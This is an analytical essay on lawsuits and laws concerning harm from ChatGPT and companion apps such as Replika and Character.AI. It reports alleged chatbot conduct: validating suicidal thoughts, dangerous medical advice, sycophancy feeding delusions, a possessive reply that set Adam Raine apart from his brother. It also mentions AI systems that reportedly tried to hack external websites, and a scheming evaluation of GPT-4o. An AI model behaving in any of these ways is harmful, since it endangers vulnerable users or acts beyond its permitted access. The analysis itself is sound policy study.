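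The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, is mainly a case about advice that a first-time user of ChatGPT could also have followed. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures, and reassured her when she described worrying symptoms. They sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, accusing it of effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

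However, her parents also describe a growing reliance on ChatGPT. She sent it 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. This reliance may have made her more willing to trust it over her doctors. But the message count isn't enough to show that she was emotionally dependent, since a software engineer could send many of those messages about code.

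Soelberg's case is mainly about delusions, but it too involves a kind of attachment. His estate alleges that ChatGPT supported his beliefs that enemies were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him. It also allegedly told him that his "love" had brought it to life and given it a soul. Believing this could have given him a reason to trust the chatbot over the people around him, which could have strengthened his delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a simpler allegation, that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

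The Raines allege both dependence and dangerous information, and it is hard to say how much their case rests on each. One test is whether a new user who asked ChatGPT the same questions on Adam's last day would have been in the same danger. If so, the main fault was in the safeguards, and a less warm chatbot with the same safeguards would have been about as dangerous. If Adam listened to ChatGPT only because he had confided in it for months, the relationship was part of the cause. The chat logs can help answer this, but they can't show what he would have done without that relationship.

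The cases over mass shootings are less closely related to emotional dependence. They are about when a company should report a dangerous user, an issue that could arise even if the user had no attachment to the chatbot. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that it shouldn't have the duty psychotherapists have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

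### How the cases compare with those against Character.AI

The table uses the plaintiffs' accounts of how people began using each chatbot and how it harmed them. A dash means the lawsuit concerns users in general.

| Case | Age of user | How use began | Alleged mechanism | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 14 | Talking to characters | Intense relationship; encouragement of suicide | Settled January 2026 |
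| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Mainly children | – | Unsafe design; misleading promotion; encouragement of self-harm | No decision reported |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 16 | Homework | Dependence; validation of suicidal thoughts; dangerous information | Undecided |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | 17, 23, 26 and 48 (those who died) | Schoolwork, recipes, work and similar | Sycophancy; psychological manipulation | Undecided; coordinated in San Francisco |
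| Soelberg and Adams estates | 56 | Seeking advice | Reinforcement of delusions | Undecided; two separate suits |
| Habib v. OpenAI | 15 | Homework and hobbies | Reinforcement of ideas about suffering and death | Undecided |
| Wan family's suit | 31 | Not reported; use began in 2023 | Dangerous medical advice; growing reliance | Undecided |
| Florida and eight other states | All ages, especially children | – | All three kinds of harm; misleading claims about safety | Undecided |

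The cases differ most clearly in how use began. Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, used a product built around characters, while most of the ChatGPT users started with ordinary tasks. This fits Shi and colleagues' theory that people come to use AI for emotional support without setting out to, but it is weak evidence for the theory. According to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, so a teenage user whose death had nothing to do with ChatGPT would probably have started with homework too.

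The ages also differ, since the ChatGPT cases include several adults. This may be because assistants harm a wider range of people, or only because a wider range of people use them.

### Why counts of cases are a poor guide to danger

There are far more lawsuits against OpenAI than against Character.AI, but some of the difference comes from several plaintiffs suing over the same event. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that seven families had already sued over it. That makes 37 lawsuits about one attack. Not every lawsuit concerns a death. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that five of eight cases in the motion to coordinate the California litigation involved wrongful-death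 claims.

Counting deaths instead of lawsuits would help, but the count would still depend heavily on how many people use each chatbot. Suppose that neither ChatGPT nor Character.AI affects suicide risk, and that 10 in every 100,000 users of each die by suicide in a year, roughly the worldwide average. That would be about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and 1,200 of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users. Many of the 120,000 would probably have left conversations that looked disturbing afterwards.

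The comparison also depends on how much time people spend on each chatbot. Suppose there were five deaths among the users of each. Character.AI has a hundredth as many users as ChatGPT, so its death rate per user would be 100 times as high. But if its users spend two hours a day on it and ChatGPT's users average ten minutes (an invented figure), people would spend 24 million hours a day on Character.AI and 200 million on ChatGPT. The death rate per hour of use would then be only about eight times as high on Character.AI.

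Even that wouldn't prove that an hour on Character.AI was more dangerous, because its users might have been at greater risk before they signed up. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, heavy Replika users reported more depression than heavy ChatGPT users. If people choose companion apps because they are already struggling, more of them will die even if the apps have no effect on them.

The cases that reach court are also an unrepresentative sample. The Raines didn't know what Adam was discussing with ChatGPT, and a family that never finds such conversations can't sue over them. Lawyers have more reason to sue a company that can pay, which makes OpenAI a more attractive target now that Character.AI is bankrupt.

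Emotional dependence alone may rarely reach court. In a case about online gambling, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims based on addiction because the state's product-liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Where similar rules apply, someone who can't cope without a chatbot but has no physical injury would struggle to bring the same kind of claim. So the lawsuits probably leave out most emotional dependence and include a lot of harm that has other causes.

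A better study would compare people who died by suicide with living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and measure how much each group had used assistants and companion apps. It would still have to account for people who turned to a chatbot because a crisis was already getting worse.

### What OpenAI changed for teenagers

After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the company determines that the teenager may be in distress. The company has also added reminders meant to discourage prolonged use, according to TheWrap. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to show teenagers less sexual, violent or graphic material and less about self-harm and eating disorders, Arab News reported.

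These measures address some of what the families describe. Adam's parents might have learned from an alert about conversations they knew nothing of. But parental controls work only if parents set them up, and filters for dangerous subjects don't stop a lonely teenager from relying on ChatGPT for company, because those conversations can contain nothing explicit.

Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, tested ChatGPT for Teens and said in October 2026 that some of its protections didn't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe version for teenagers. Arab News reported that in the tests, ChatGPT couldn't or didn't detect that a user was a child. That would be a serious weakness, because teenagers whom the system treats as adults wouldn't get the teen version's protections.

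OpenAI has defended ChatGPT partly by saying that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. Laura Zimmerman, who directs Common Sense Media's research on young people and AI, questioned whether the company knows which of its users are teenagers. Any teenagers it fails to identify would be missing from that average.

Even a correct average would be only mildly reassuring, because it can include a few very heavy users. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for eight minutes a day and five use it for two hours, the average is under 14 minutes. It would be easier to judge whether the protections reach the teenagers most at risk if OpenAI published how much time the heaviest users spend and how often their parents receive alerts.

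## Do laws treat assistants and companion apps as one category?

Laws differ on whether assistants and companion apps belong in one category. California's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, while New York's fits Replika much better. China's definition depends on whether a product maintains an emotional relationship with users. The nine American states that sued OpenAI didn't need a definition, because general consumer law applies to all kinds of products.

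### Three ways to draw the line

A law can classify chatbots by how companies market them. This is easy to apply because advertisements are public. But a company could avoid a law on companion apps by calling its companion an assistant, and the law would not cover people who become attached to ChatGPT.

A law can instead classify chatbots by what they can do. A company then can't change its chatbot's category by changing the advertising, but almost any modern chatbot might count as a companion, because a model that can write a sympathetic letter for a user can also reply sympathetically when that user confides in it.

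A law can instead apply only when a conversation becomes emotional. This matches the risk most closely, but it requires software or a person to examine the conversation.

### California's test of capability

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition doesn't mention marketing.

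The law excludes bots that people use only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and similar work. It also excludes video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, sex or anything outside the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals it made. People injured by a violation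 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Of these duties, only the break reminders relate closely to dependence, and the company doesn't have to give them to adults.

Legislators seem to have had companion apps in mind. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which it describes as "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots". Yet its examples of harm include a Californian teenager who used ChatGPT.

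In the same document, the trade group TechNet complains that the definition still includes general-purpose models. It asks whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also reads the law broadly, saying that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exclusion applies.

### New York's test of design

The New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the law joins these three criteria with "and", a chatbot that meets only two seems to fall outside it.

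The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This is the closest either state comes to basing coverage on what a product is sold for.

Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell all users, including adults, that they aren't talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

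The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* considers California's definition slightly broader than New York's because it doesn't require memory or unprompted questions. But a legal commentary on Mondaq argues that New York's law also covers chatbots that merely act as companions. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "designed" in the law, unless a company's decision to let its assistant behave this way counts as design.

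### China's test of continuing emotional interaction

China published its final rules on human-like interaction services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. An earlier draft did not make clear whether the rules would cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The final rules cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, but only if these involve no continuing emotional interaction (full translation in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). A work assistant that comforts the same user every night could therefore lose its exemption.

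China's rules address emotional dependence much more directly than the American laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules ban catering to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Companies can't design a service to replace social contact. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This seems to rule out most of the replies De Freitas and colleagues got when they said goodbye to companion apps.

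If users show signs of dependence, a pop-up must remind them that they are talking to an AI. According to the translation, all users must also get a reminder about the time after every two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties this reminder to signs of dependence as well. Minors can't have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Companies must also notify users before closing a service, if they can.

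The fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is little for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

China's new rules have already affected general-purpose assistants. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in July that they would remove features for creating characters with fixed personalities. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June. The companies kept the assistants, so they apparently regarded the characters as the main legal risk. Their decisions don't settle whether an ordinary Doubao conversation about a divorce counts as continuing emotional interaction.

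Some users mourned the characters, as Replika's users had in 2023. The rules require companies to let users copy their chat records starting on 15 July, but Qwen said it would disable user-made characters on 10 July. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to recover their data.

### Bills in the United States in 2026

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companion chatbots for under-18s. It defines a companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes a second, wider category, "AI chatbot", which covers most software that can answer open-ended questions.

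The original bill would have required age checks for both categories. Senators limited the checks to companions before the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). They also dropped a requirement for chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they aren't human, but kept a notice at the start of each conversation. The amendment made the distinction between companions and assistants much more important, because a company whose chatbot counts as a companion would have to check every user's age and turn children away.

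Other proposals draw that distinction less sharply. The SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators introduced in June, would apply to AI chatbot providers generally, though one of its aims is to address children's reliance on chatbots for companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The New York Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* would stop AI companions from using features that the bill classifies as unsafe for minors.

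### Four products under four definitions

The table applies the wording of each definition to two companion apps, an assistant and a shop's customer-service bot. The entries are readings of the text, not court rulings. The China entries assume that the company offers the product there, because Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to services run from abroad.

| Product | California | New York | China | GUARD Act (bill) |
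|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Character.AI | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered for most characters |
| ChatGPT | Disputed; probably covered | Disputed; probably not covered | Depends on how it is used | Disputed |
| Customer-service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that | Excluded unless emotional interaction continues | Not covered |

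Replika is easy to classify as a companion app because Luka sells it as a relationship, and the app has a memory and asks users about their feelings. Character.AI is slightly harder to classify because users write its characters, and some, such as the narrator of a text adventure, may never ask about users' feelings. But the company runs the service, and many of the characters plainly simulate a friend or lover.

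On a natural reading, ChatGPT fits California's definition of a companion chatbot because it can meet some people's social needs and remember those people from one conversation to the next. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't apply, because it covers only bots with no other use. OpenAI's best argument would be that legislators were worried about a different kind of product.

The same facts suggest that New York's law, by contrast, doesn't cover ChatGPT. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks, and the chatbot mostly waits for the user to raise a subject. A lawyer for the state could reply that a general-purpose product isn't *primarily* for efficiency or research, and that a chatbot that responds to a recipe request by asking "how are you coping?" has asked an unprompted emotional question.

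A woman who has instructed ChatGPT to act as her husband has the kind of relationship that New York's law describes, but she, not OpenAI, designed it. The law might therefore not protect her, even though it would protect a Replika user with a weaker attachment.

The GUARD Act could penalise careful training. OpenAI used advice from mental-health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and a plaintiff might cite this as evidence that the company designed ChatGPT for therapeutic communication. OpenAI could answer that it trained ChatGPT to refer people in distress to other sources of help.

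A customer-service bot is clearly excluded only while it handles nothing but customer service. If a shop builds one on a general-purpose model and doesn't restrict the subject, a lonely customer could come back every evening to talk. In California, the shop might lose the exclusion because of how the customer used the bot. Before the law passed, Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* advised businesses to consider limiting what their chatbots can do or to document that they are mainly for service.

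### Action in Italy and by the Federal Trade Commission

Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika more than two years before these laws existed. It applied European privacy law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for using people's data. The authority reasoned that Replika's developer, Luka, couldn't rely on a contract with children, because children can't make such a contract under Italian law, and the app had no real age checks. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

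Privacy law covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. At the end of March 2023, less than two months after its order against Replika, the same authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Both actions raised concerns about age checks, but the other main complaints against ChatGPT were about how OpenAI collected and used personal data. Only the Replika order cited risks to emotionally vulnerable people, so it was an early warning about companion apps specifically.

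On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, particularly chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked makers of both general-purpose assistants and companion apps what they were doing to protect young users. The inquiry covered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, but did not include Luka, which makes Replika.

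The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings from this inquiry by early December 2026, but its records could still affect the lawsuits. In January 2026, a lawyer asked for internal FTC documents on harm to children. Law Street Media identifies the lawyer's firm as the one representing Megan Garcia. If the documents show that FTC staff warned the companies about emotional dependence, plaintiffs could use them to argue that the companies should have foreseen it.

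The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The confirmation came after companies disclosed that their AI systems had tried to hack external websites. The FTC has given few details, and nothing public connects the investigation to emotional dependence.

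### Regulating patterns over time

Shi and colleagues consider California's definition reasonably broad, but want it to explicitly include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If people often start confiding in an assistant while using it for something else, a law limited to companion apps protects only a small share of them.

They also object that existing laws deal with single conversations. A notice that a chatbot isn't human, or a referral to a crisis line, responds to something happening at that moment. Neither would detect a woman who has rung her sister a little less often every month since she began talking to ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues therefore propose rules about how people's use changes over time:

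- When someone signs up, the company would warn them that they may come to use the chatbot for emotional support and to prefer it to people.
- The chatbot would tell users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support.
- It would periodically encourage them to share their concerns with a friend, relative or professional.
- Companies would have to separate emotional conversations from their measures of engagement, and limit what the chatbot remembers from them.
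- Major platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness or less human contact.

The rule on engagement has the clearest rationale. A company that doesn't count emotional conversations as successes has less reason to prolong them, and the rule doesn't require interrupting anyone's conversation.

The limit on memory is harder to justify. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory made no difference to loneliness. Without memory of past conversations, a chatbot might also fail to detect that a user is becoming steadily more desperate, and a bereaved person would have to explain the death again in each new conversation.

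Cause and effect would be as hard to separate in the audits as in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The audits would be much more useful if companies also had to test changes on randomly chosen groups of users and publish the effects on those users' social lives.

### Objections to broader laws

Industry groups mostly object to the effect on ordinary uses. TechNet argued that periodic reminders, annual reports and audits would burden general-purpose models without making users much safer, and that people could sue over a glitch that delayed one notice. California's legislators addressed some of these concerns. The final law requires no audits, and it requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. The remaining duties look fairly light for a company that already refers suicidal users to a crisis line, though lawsuits are a real risk.

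Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and still fails to protect children. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and worries that bans would cut children off from useful tools. This worry is a stronger objection to banning minors than to requiring a crisis protocol, because a ban on ChatGPT would also take away a homework tutor, while a protocol takes nothing from children who never need it.

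Notices could also hurt the people they are meant to help. Someone describing a panic attack may take "remember, I am not a human" as a rejection. Such reminders may also do little to reduce dependence, because many attached users, like the women Feng and colleagues interviewed, already know they are talking to an AI. A notice at the start of a conversation, as in the amended GUARD Act, would avoid the worst interruptions. A crisis-line referral is useful only if it comes while the person is in distress, so its wording matters more than its timing.

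Rules that depend on the content of private conversations require companies to monitor them. Mistakes would also be common. If 3% of conversations involve emotional support, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would send more mistaken notices than correct ones. Software can check conversations without any employee reading them, as it did in Phang and colleagues' study, and California's reports must not contain personal information. But users may still be uncomfortable with software checking their conversations for signs of loneliness.

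Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act but questioned whether the data required for its age checks would be secure, Newsmax reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the amended bill still threatened privacy and free expression and left important definitions unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). Unclear definitions make the privacy problem worse, because a cautious company might check the identity of every adult who uses its assistant in case a court later classifies the assistant as a companion.

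China's rules go furthest, requiring companies to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when the user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. This might give the family a chance to step in, but a teenager who fears their parents might stop telling the chatbot anything, including things that would have led it to suggest a crisis line.

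## Should companion-app harms count against the assistants?

Trade groups, legislators and researchers disagree about whether harm on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI is evidence about assistants such as ChatGPT. Some treat the two as separate products, and others treat them as one technology. A third view is that harm on companion apps is evidence about an assistant to the extent that the same causes are present in the assistant. The answer affects how to judge OpenAI's claim that the stakes were low enough for it to release ChatGPT early and learn from it safely.

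### Separate products

Replika's website describes it as "The AI companion who cares", according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Its maker, Luka, gives it an avatar and charges extra for romance. Heavy Replika users report much more love for it than heavy ChatGPT users do for ChatGPT. Someone who falls in love with Replika is using it as Luka intended. What happens to them is evidence about the effects of selling love, and only weak evidence about ChatGPT.

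Technology companies have pressed this view on California's legislators. CCIA (2025), a trade group, objected that the state's companion chatbot bill could cover tutoring or mock interview tools not designed to simulate a human companion. Another trade group, TechNet, argued that general-purpose models are "significantly less likely to cause confusion about whether it is a bot", according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. Both groups had an interest in a narrower law, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. TechNet's version has a more serious problem, because people can love a chatbot without being confused about what it is.

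*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* argues that emotional bonds with AI bring harms, such as manipulation and infidelity, that task-oriented AI doesn't. The study examined 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to a Replika forum, and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of the excerpts. The argument is plausible, but the study covered only Replika, so it couldn't check whether ChatGPT does the same things. Users also chose which excerpts to post, so 29.3% isn't a rate for ordinary conversations.

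Replika's co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, also separates the categories, but she suggests that ChatGPT may be more likely than a companion to encourage delusions because people treat it as an oracle (TBPN Digest, *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash*, 2025). She has a product to defend too, but separating the categories, as she does, doesn't automatically make assistants look safe.

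### One technology

The opposing view is that companion-app harms should count because the products have so much in common. Replika once ran on an OpenAI model, and Chai adapted its training method from OpenAI's. People also use the products in overlapping ways, confiding in ChatGPT and asking Replika for help with their writing. If the same kind of model can produce the same kind of attachment under either brand, a death should not be ignored just because it involved a companion app.

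In a letter to colleagues, the office of Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's law, said the bill was written to cover general-purpose chatbots that companies don't market as companions (California State Senate, 2025). Shi and colleagues likewise want laws to depend on what systems do in practice rather than what their makers designed them to do. Manoli and colleagues reject the division between companions and assistants and describe a spectrum instead.

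A 2025 review in Psychiatric Times pooled reports of harm from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Replika and many other chatbots, including Woebot and Wysa, which are built for mental health. Pooling reports is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't show how often any one product causes harm, and the reviewers call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal". It would be unfair to blame ChatGPT for a jealous persona that only Replika had.

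### Shared causes

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) come closest to the third view in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They trace each harmful trait of a chatbot back to possible causes, such as training for engagement, and forward to possible effects, such as reduced autonomy. A company could use the same method to check which of those causes apply to its own product. The researchers describe their causal links as speculative hypotheses for others to test.

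They don't fit neatly into the third camp, though, because they count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion to a man who confides in it every night and a tool to his colleague who uses it for spreadsheets.

The advantage of tracing causes over both alternatives is that the answer can change when a product does. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that positioned ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. If a company pursues that goal, evidence from companion apps becomes more relevant to its assistant, even if the company never uses the word "companion". The disadvantage is that someone has to work out what caused the harm in companion apps.

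### Sewell Setzer's death, cause by cause

People on all sides cite the death of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI. No court decided whether the app contributed to his death, so the causes below are only possible ones.

Shortly before Sewell died, one of the characters he talked to asked him to "come home" to her, according to Knox and colleagues. A request like that makes sense only within a shared fiction. ChatGPT doesn't start one by default, but it will join one that a user starts. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) describes Ayrin, a married woman whose ChatGPT boyfriend was called Leo. Companion-app harms caused by a persona are therefore relevant to some assistant users, but not most.

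Padilla's letter describes Sewell's relationship with the chatbot as romantic and sexual. OpenAI didn't sell ChatGPT for sexual role-play, although some people used it that way. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations. Allowing them would make Sewell's case more relevant to adult users of ChatGPT than it was when he died.

Knox and colleagues describe the companion-app character Sewell talked to as repeatedly possessive, and say that he became more isolated as the relationship intensified. Nobody has published a test of how often ChatGPT tries to stop users from leaving. But in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that when his son Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had seen only what Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything. It added, "And I'm still here.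 Still listening. Still your friend."

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* classes a chatbot as a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on how far it started the harmful exchange and how directly it took part. Users usually raise the subject with an assistant, so the assistant probably enables harm more often than it starts it. In the exchange Raine describes, Adam brought up his brother, but ChatGPT made the unfavourable comparison.

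Knox and colleagues suggest that Sewell had a delusion that the chatbot encouraged, and they connect this to sycophancy, the tendency to be too agreeable. General-purpose assistants can be sycophantic too, as OpenAI's failed update of April 2025 showed.

General-purpose assistants are as constantly available as companion apps. Raine told senators that ChatGPT "was always available" to Adam, and Ayrin valued the same thing in Leo.

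**Sudden changes** to the app were the main cause of the grief among Replika's users in 2023, though they don't appear in Knox and colleagues' account of Sewell's death. Users of assistants face this risk too. The Boston Globe (2025) describes a woman whose companions depend on OpenAI's servers, so an upgrade could change them at any time.

Counting the causes that assistants share with companion apps can't show how much of the risk they share, because some causes may do harm only in combination. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 users of a companion app become dependent. If agreeable replies and constant availability are enough to explain six of those cases, an assistant with both features and similar users should produce about six per 1,000 as well. If the two features do harm only when combined with a persona, the assistant should produce almost none, except among people who create a persona for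 themselves. No experiment has distinguished between these possibilities.

The comparison also depends on the date, because ChatGPT gained voice, memory and a warmer manner after its release.

| Possible cause | ChatGPT at launch, November 2022 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Only if the user asked for one, and hard to sustain | Easier to sustain with voice and memory |
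| Sexual role-play | Not sold as a feature | Not sold as a feature; some users obtained it |
| Retention tactics | No good evidence | Possessive replies alleged in the Raine case |
| Agreeable replies | Probably, to an unknown extent | Yes, and much worse for a few days in April 2025 |
| Constant availability | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden change | Possible, but users had less shared history to lose | Yes, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o |

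Companion harms are therefore better evidence about GPT-4o than about the first ChatGPT. Anyone who had watched Replika's users in February 2023 could also have predicted that some people would grieve if OpenAI abruptly removed a model they were attached to. OpenAI did this in August 2025, and some users grieved. This gives some support for tracing causes, although it concerns grief and doesn't show that an assistant would contribute to a death.

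### Benefits and safeguards

People who don't count companion apps' harms against assistants shouldn't count the apps' benefits in assistants' favour either. They then couldn't defend ChatGPT by citing the thirty students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, or the experiments in which companion chatbots briefly relieved loneliness.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called conversations with ChatGPT "highly net-positive" and some uses "borderline therapeutic", according to Coda Story. He said people had told him of repaired marriages and reconciliations with estranged relatives. Someone who separates general-purpose assistants from companion apps can fairly cite these stories, since they come from ChatGPT users, but they are no better as evidence than users' stories of harm. A company that claims credit for emotional support also can't easily call it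 a misuse of its product.

Anyone who pools the harms of assistants and companion apps should also count their safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, its 2025 retraining greatly reduced the replies that broke its policy on emotional reliance. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. If all these products are one technology, these results show that it can be made safer, which weakens the argument that dependence is inherent in it. By the same rule, Character.AI deserves credit for banning under-18s from open-ended chats, a stricter measure than OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT. But a safeguard counts only from the day it takes effect, so OpenAI's October 2025 training did nothing for someone who had become dependent the year before.

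But adding up benefits and harms doesn't settle every question. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, or with a more responsibly designed one. So a lonely man could be better off with ChatGPT than without it and still have been harmed by a version that discouraged him from seeing his friends. They also don't subtract benefits to other people, so Replika's help to one student doesn't cancel out its harm to another user, though that help does matter to whether releasing Replika was a good decision overall.

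### What "low stakes" means

On 11 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the company's approach at the TED conference, saying that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. Adam Raine died the same day. His father asked "low stakes for who?" when he quoted the remark to senators five months later.

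Altman's argument is better than that painful coincidence suggests. Some problems appear only after release, and if a company kept everything secret until its models were powerful, it and the public would make their first mistakes with a dangerous system.

This argument is mainly about catastrophe. When asked about the biggest risks, Altman named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and a loss of control over models that improve themselves. He then mentioned "a lot of other stuff", such as disinformation and models saying things people dislike, but not emotional dependence. The claim that early assistants couldn't cause a catastrophe is strong, and companion-app harms don't refute it, however many there are.

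People may still have been seriously hurt. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, an outside group, Apollo Research, concludes that the model was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", meaning that it probably couldn't deceive its overseers with disastrous results. In the next section, OpenAI warns that users might become emotionally reliant on the model. Both statements could be correct, because a model can be too weak to deceive its overseers and still be good enough company for someone to depend on.

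The number of users also matters, because when many people use a chatbot, even a slight change in how it replies has high stakes. Raine told senators that Altman had estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. This is an estimate of how many people in danger use the product, and most or all of them might have died anyway. But if ChatGPT's replies changed the outcome for one in a hundred of them, for better or worse, that would be 15 people a week, or 780 a year.

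Altman called the stakes only "relatively" low. In 2025 they may well have been low compared with those of a future system that could design a pathogen, but they could still have been high compared with those of most consumer products. A grieving family has no reason to judge them against the future system.

### What OpenAI could have known, 2022–2024

Whether it was reasonable to call early release low stakes depends on what was known at each release.

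When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Replika's users had been writing publicly about attachment for five years. Knox and colleagues also mention a man whom an AI companion encouraged to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. She died in September 2022, so this must have happened before ChatGPT came out, though other companies could have learned from it only once it became public. Attachment to chatbots was therefore foreseeable, but no one had good evidence that a text-only assistant with no memory of earlier conversations would make many people dependent.

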